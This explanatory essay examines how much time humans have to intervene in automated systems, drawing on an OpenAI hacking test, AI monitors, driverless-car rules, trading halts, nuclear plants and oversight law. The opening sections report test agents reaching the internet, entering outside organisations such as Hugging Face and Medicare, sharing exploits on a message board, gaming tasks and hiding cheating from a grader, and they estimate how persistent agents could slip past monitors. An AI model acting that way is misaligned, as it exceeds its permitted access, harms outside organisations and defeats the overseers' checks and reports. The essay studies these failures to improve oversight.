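In late May, OpenAI had more than six weeks, and could have changed how it trained and isolated the agents before starting more hacking tests. On 27 June, stopping the test would have given responders time to find out what else the agents had done, though it would also have delayed the result. A paused test is also a safe state, because nobody outside the company depends on it.

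By 8 July, the best option was to cut the agents off from the internet and warn the organisations they might try to enter. After 11 July, people could only limit the damage. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials, but nobody could undo the agents' download of four private collections of its code.

Earlier notice would not have guaranteed a good outcome. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. A pause that ends as soon as the known fault is repaired may only delay the next incident. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

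Another case took longer to come to light. On 18 June, one of OpenAI's systems accessed Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later and too late to stop the access, and reported it in September.

Because the Medicare access was discovered late, OpenAI also missed a warning about the later break-in. The access came nine days before the alert of 27 June and 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If responders had known that a system had recently entered an outside organisation's computers, they would have had a much stronger reason to stop the test.

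### A machine that does not know it is in trouble

A car's takeover request, like the query a Waymo car sends at an unlit traffic light, depends on the car to detect and report its own difficulty.

Some agents ask for help. Anthropic reports that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. But an agent can ask only about problems it recognises, so it has no reason to ask when it misunderstands what the user wants and is confident in its interpretation.

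The hacking test given to OpenAI's agents contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. An agent that reported it could not solve a task would have drawn attention to a possible fault in the test, but the agents kept searching for other ways to get the answer.

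Training had made this behaviour more common, because agents in some earlier tasks had earned rewards after going beyond the tools they were supposed to use. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from an automatic grader. The overseer needs another person or system to raise the alarm, because such an agent may never ask for help, even if it is not trying to avoid being shut down.

A limit on working time could serve as a crude substitute. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer on a task were more likely to join the message board. If each agent had to stop and report after a fixed amount of effort, people would learn sooner which tasks were impossible. The limit would also stop agents that were making slow but legitimate progress, and one purpose of the test was to find out what agents can do with a lot of time.

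### Automatic monitors

A more precise method is to have a second AI model review what an agent is doing. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's coding product, a second model checks actions that need special permission and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI had not used this mode in the hacking tests. It later ran the reviewer on a sample of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

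These results are promising but preliminary. OpenAI already knew that the records contained an attack, and the report gives no false-alarm rate for harmless work. Each record also contained many dangerous actions, and the reviewer needed to catch only one to alert somebody, so it could miss several and still be useful. A monitor would have only one chance to catch an agent that does harm in a single step.

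Anthropic has published error rates for a similar monitor in Claude Code. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

A false-stop rate of 0.4% is low for one user but high for a large group of agents. Suppose 1,200 agents each take 100 actions an hour, and a person needs five minutes to examine each stop. The monitor then produces 480 false stops an hour, enough to keep 40 people busy. To manage with two people, the company would need a false-stop rate of 0.02%. Raising the alarm threshold that far would probably make the monitor miss more of the actions it should stop.

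To reduce the load on users, Anthropic's system turns to them only after its monitor has blocked an agent three times in a row or 20 times in total. Until then, the agent responds to each block by looking for another way to do the task. This spares users many false alarms but gives a persistent agent more attempts. If the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes three harmful attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one past it.

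A monitor's mistakes may not be independent, because it is likely to misjudge similar actions in the same way. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also share the agent's mistaken assumptions. In their written reasoning, OpenAI's agents openly described their attempts to deceive the grader. The attempts OpenAI found did not alter the records its monitors received, so monitors that read this reasoning had good evidence. A future agent might not state its plans so clearly.

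### Automatic pauses

A monitor that only raises an alert still needs a person to respond. OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity two weeks before the break-in, but staff decided the test could continue. An automatic pause would have stopped the test at the alert until someone approved resuming it. When an alert gives people reason for doubt, such a pause switches the system from veto control, where it runs unless someone stops it, to consent control, where it runs only if someone approves.

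False stops are a fair objection, but they do little harm in many tests. Suppose a needless pause loses one day of work and a missed warning loses 14, since OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. If a pause would have prevented that loss, pausing at every alert is worthwhile as long as more than 1 alert in 15 is real. Including the damage to Hugging Face would justify pausing on even weaker evidence.

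People may undermine an automatic pause by routinely restarting the machine. After 50 false alerts in a row, a tired responder may approve the next restart within seconds. OpenAI set a stricter condition for restarting after another incident in September 2026. It stopped the training run involved, paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The length of the pause then depends on what people have learned and repaired, although the company still decides for itself when it has done enough.

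A company can also pause only the agents that the monitor has flagged, so that a false alarm interrupts less work. This would have worked badly against agents that shared their discoveries, because those still running could have used what a stopped agent had found. When several connected agents trigger alerts within a short time, stopping the whole group is safer.

The same rule could be dangerous for a fleet of taxis. If a surge in requests made every car stop where it was, the pause would cause the traffic jam it was meant to prevent. A better response would be to stop accepting passengers and send the cars to parking spaces a few at a time while the streets are still clear. In San Francisco, this would have had to start before 5 p.m. A false alarm would have cost Waymo some fares on one of the last Saturdays before Christmas.

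## Ways to secure more time, and what the rules require

Designers and managers can often give people more time by deciding in advance what a machine does when nobody helps it. For example, if Waymo had parked its taxis early in the San Francisco power cut, its staff would have coped without answering questions any faster. Each method has drawbacks, and the law requires such measures only in some fields.

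### Ten seconds, and then the car stops

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car must perform a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally in its own lane.

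| Time after the takeover request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Alerts the driver and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the alert and adds a physical one, such as a vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre |
| About 19 s | Comes to rest, if it was travelling at 130 km/h |

The last row assumes the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then slows by 4 metres per second every second, the usual limit for this manoeuvre. The car covers 524 metres in all. From 60 km/h, it would need about 14 seconds and 201 metres to stop.

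The regulation also uses staged warnings. Before any takeover request, the car checks for signs that the driver is available, such as eye and head movements. If it detects too few, it gives a separate warning, and after at most 15 seconds of this it must issue the request. The early warning gets the driver to look up and put down the phone, which does no harm even if it proves unnecessary, and leaves the driver less to do when the request comes. The drawback is more interruptions, and drivers may learn to ignore early warnings that are rarely followed by a takeover request.

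The car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, but this doesn't guarantee ten seconds' warning of a hazard. A car at 130 km/h that first detects a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead would reach it in 5.5 seconds. In this emergency, the regulation requires the car to act by itself. If the car can foresee the problem, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop in time without the driver. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

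A car stopped in a motorway lane can be hit by another vehicle, as the Honda in San Antonio was in 2024. With the illustrative takeover times used earlier, a million requests would leave about 3,000 cars braking to a halt in traffic. That is much better than leaving them with nobody in control, but the risk of a collision gives manufacturers a reason to make takeover requests rare.

### Making the harm build up more slowly

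The damage that a faulty machine does before people stop it is roughly

damage = damage per minute × minutes needed to stop it.

Designers can reduce the first number even when they can do little about the second. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began using new software that it had installed wrongly on one of eight servers. That server sent millions of unwanted orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost around $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. While searching for the cause, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

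A limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders in the first few minutes, before anyone understood them. The SEC, the US market regulator, later faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls of this kind. It also found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them, so the firm missed more than an hour of possible warning.

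Releasing a change in small steps has a similar effect. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, and people had to repair many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged releases for such updates.

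The other 99% of customers then wait two hours longer for protection, which matters if attackers are already using the weakness the update is meant to cover. A small first step also does not protect against a fault that takes longer than two hours to appear.

### Trading halts

A stock exchange can stop its trading systems altogether, because a halted market is fairly safe. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes. They halt again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. During a halt, people can check whether a fall reflects real news or a malfunction, and buyers have time to return. A 7% fall triggered a halt four times in March 2020.

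Even a short halt can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the prices of shares and of futures contracts based on them fell within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. At 2:45 p.m., the exchange's computers paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. According to the official American investigation, the contract's price stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover. The pause interrupted the selling, though it was too short for anyone to work out what had happened.

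The pause did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling until they traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of these trades, and the SEC introduced pauses for individual shares. Stopping one part of a connected system may leave the rest able to do damage, as with the group of AI agents that kept working after OpenAI's first repairs.

Halts can also speed up a fall, because traders who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can. In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closing it for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the market fell 5% in about a quarter of an hour, halted, and reached 7% within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Bad economic news was also driving prices down, so it is hard to tell how much the rule contributed. But its two thresholds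 were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States, so prices had very little room to move after the first halt before the market closed.

### Grace periods in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers go further and design plants that need no human action at the start of an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a *grace period* as the time for which a plant keeps a safety function working without any action by staff, and puts the typical range at 20 minutes to 12 hours. Many European designs rely on automatic systems for the first 30 minutes, before operators must act in the control room, and allow an hour before anyone must act elsewhere in the plant.

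A grace period also reduces the pressure to act on a first impression. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically after a valve stuck open. Within about five minutes, operators had cut back the flow because a misleading reading led them to think the reactor had too much water, and about half the core melted. A crew that knows it has half an hour has less reason to intervene before it understands the readings, although a longer grace period would not have stopped the operators from touching the controls.

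*Passive* reactors rely on gravity, evaporation and the natural movement of air and water, so they need no powered pumps in an accident. The AP1000, an American design, has a large water tank above the steel vessel that encloses the reactor. The water runs down over the steel and carries heat away for 72 hours without operators or outside electricity. After that, somebody has to supply more water. NuScale, which designs small reactors that sit in a shared pool, claims that its reactors can cool themselves indefinitely.

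Waiting makes a reactor easier to cool, because its heat output declines after shutdown. By a standard approximation, a reactor that has run for a year produces about 6% of its full heat immediately after it stops, 1.2% after half an hour and 0.3% after three days. An AP1000, which produces 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power, would produce about 40 megawatts after half an hour and 11 after three days. People who take over after three days therefore have to provide much less cooling than they would have in the first half-hour.

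Securing time this way is expensive because engineers have to build the tank, support its weight and show that the water will flow after an earthquake. When a plant responds to emergencies automatically, its operators also get even less practice at handling them, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

### Practising without the machine

The remaining method is to shorten the time people need to respond. Apollo's controllers did this by rehearsing computer alarms before the landing. Other organisations write that staff will "switch to manual" but don't check whether staff can do so.

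In March 2019, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, spread through Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company had to stop some production lines but ran others by hand, and retired workers came back to show colleagues how. They had learned the work before it was computerised, and a company that automates from its first day has no such workers to call on.

A usable fallback plan names the event that triggers it and a person who may order it without asking permission. It also limits how long staff may take to stabilise the process by hand. If 59 randomly chosen crews all meet that limit in a drill, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of its crews would. With ten randomly chosen crews, it can be 95% confident only that at least 74% would.

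A drill has to resemble the emergency. Casner's simulator experiment with Boeing 747 pilots showed that announced drills make people look better prepared than they are. Unannounced drills on real equipment interrupt production and can cause accidents. A good simulator avoids these problems, but it can reproduce only the failures its builders thought of.

### What UN, EU and US rules require

Regulation 157 is unusual in giving a number of seconds. The UN forum that wrote it adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules come in two parallel texts, one for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and one for countries, such as the United States, that let manufacturers certify their own. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks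 vehicle rules, the first text covers cars, buses and goods vehicles.

Regulation 157 assumes a driver who can resume control. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the new rules also allow vehicles without such a driver, provided the manufacturer runs a safety management system and makes a *safety case*, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* adds that the manufacturer must support the safety case with simulations, track tests and road tests, and report on the vehicles after sale. The GlobalAutoRegs summary gives no standard handover time.

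The change moves much of the burden from the driver to the manufacturer. A fixed ten seconds is easy to check but is the same for a clear road and a crowded junction. A safety case can fit the time to the situation, if the regulator has the expertise to challenge the manufacturer's figures. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology. The agenda for the same June meeting included amendments to Regulation 157, according to the Council of the EU, so some details of the older rule may change.

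Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or control parts of a medical device. Providers must design them so that an overseer can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and intervene. The overseer must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's autonomy. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority.

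Article 14 sets no time requirement for any of this. A stop button on a recruitment program easily meets the article's terms, because the applications can wait. A system that controls a patient's breathing would need a specially designed safe state, such as a simpler backup that keeps the air flowing.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also exempts military systems.

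The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or switch to consent control, asking an operator before continuing.

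The directive does not set a minimum time for operators to respond. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive leaves open what level of judgment is "appropriate" and who decides. A single minimum would hardly suit both a drone that searches for hours and a battery that has a minute to stop a missile, but the department could require a tested minimum for each weapon.

Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The exemption makes sense because these weapons are useless unless they act quickly. But supervision is also weakest in these cases, as Patriot crews found in 2003. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities.

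The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June and notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. That put the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it, and the 2023 text is still the latest publicly known version. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", again without specifying a time. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how the update would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks.

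| Rule | What it requires | Time specified |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver can take over, and the car stops by itself if nobody does | At least 10 s before the car starts to stop, except after a severe failure |
| UN rules of June 2026 | The manufacturer shows that the system is safe, even with nobody to take over | No standard handover time in the published summary |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer can override the system or halt it in a safe state | None |
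| US Directive 3000.09 | Operators can exercise judgment and deactivate functions | No number; the attack must stay within the time they intended |

### Who takes the blame

A duty to oversee a system can do harm if the person responsible has too little time to carry it out. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, and the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong.

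In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and finds that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then make a faulty program look acceptable and let the officials who chose it shift responsibility to the overseer. Manheim and Homewood similarly complain that the EU AI Act's claim that human oversight is effective is "asserted without evidence", and that the Act leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is. They think a person who only approves decisions already made provides just "a veneer of human oversight".

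The best-known case is less one-sided than this criticism suggests. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her, and the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before hitting her. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

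No human could have responded to the alert in 0.2 seconds. But Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also blamed Uber for weak safety management and for doing too little to keep drivers from becoming complacent. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's failure to do her job, but Uber had designed that job to depend on a kind of attention that people are known to lose after about half an hour.

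Supporters of human oversight can reply that a duty to oversee is meaningful once someone has tested that people can carry it out. Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control if designers build the system for that purpose and can give a substantive argument that it works. Green wants agencies to produce evidence of this before they adopt an algorithm. For a handover, the evidence would be the distribution of times that unprepared people need when doing the real job, compared with the time available. If too many people are late, the organisation has to lengthen the time, automate the response or leave the system switched off.

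This reply is convincing for organisations, but it does not settle whether individual overseers deserve blame. Suppose a company's tests show that 2% of overseers respond too late, and the regulator accepts that rate. In a million handovers, about 20,000 people will respond too late, as the company and the regulator expected. Blaming each of them for a rate that others approved would recreate the crumple zone, and the successful test might even be used as evidence against them.

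The law can protect people from blame until they have had time to take over. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, a person in an approved self-driving car is not criminally liable for how it drives until she takes over or the time allowed for the handover runs out. Until then, a legal entity, usually the manufacturer, is responsible for the car's driving, which gives it a reason to choose the handover time carefully.

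### When more time does not help

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows how hours can pass in an emergency without improving the choices. When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, reactor 1 shut down automatically. But a reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so it is safe only while it is being cooled. Reactor 1 had a passive cooler that could work for about eight hours without more water. Operators had been switching the cooler on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and it was off when the tsunami cut the power about 50 minutes after the earthquake.

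The loss of power also blacked out the instruments that showed whether the cooler was running. According to the Japanese government's investigation, nobody on the shift had ever used the cooler in a real event. They needed practice with it more than they needed extra time. Managers assumed for hours that the cooler was working, and by evening the fuel was melting. Eight hours of cooling could have given staff time to bring in water with fire engines, though not enough time to restore power.

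American legislators have a similar concern about soldiers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft law would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills". The draft may not pass. If those skills are fading, a longer warning will not by itself help an unpractised operator make the right choice.

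On the evening after the tsunami, Fukushima's staff were pumping seawater into reactor 1. A company executive at the prime minister's office phoned the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Yoshida quietly told his staff to ignore the order he was about to give, then gave it aloud for headquarters to hear. The pumping continued, but if Yoshida had obeyed, it would have stopped while the plant waited for permission.

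Designers of AI systems can create the same delay by contract. The White House memorandum requires assurance that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation. But engineers who discover a dangerous fault could also have to find an official who can approve a shutdown, and the memorandum sets no limit on how long that official may take to answer.
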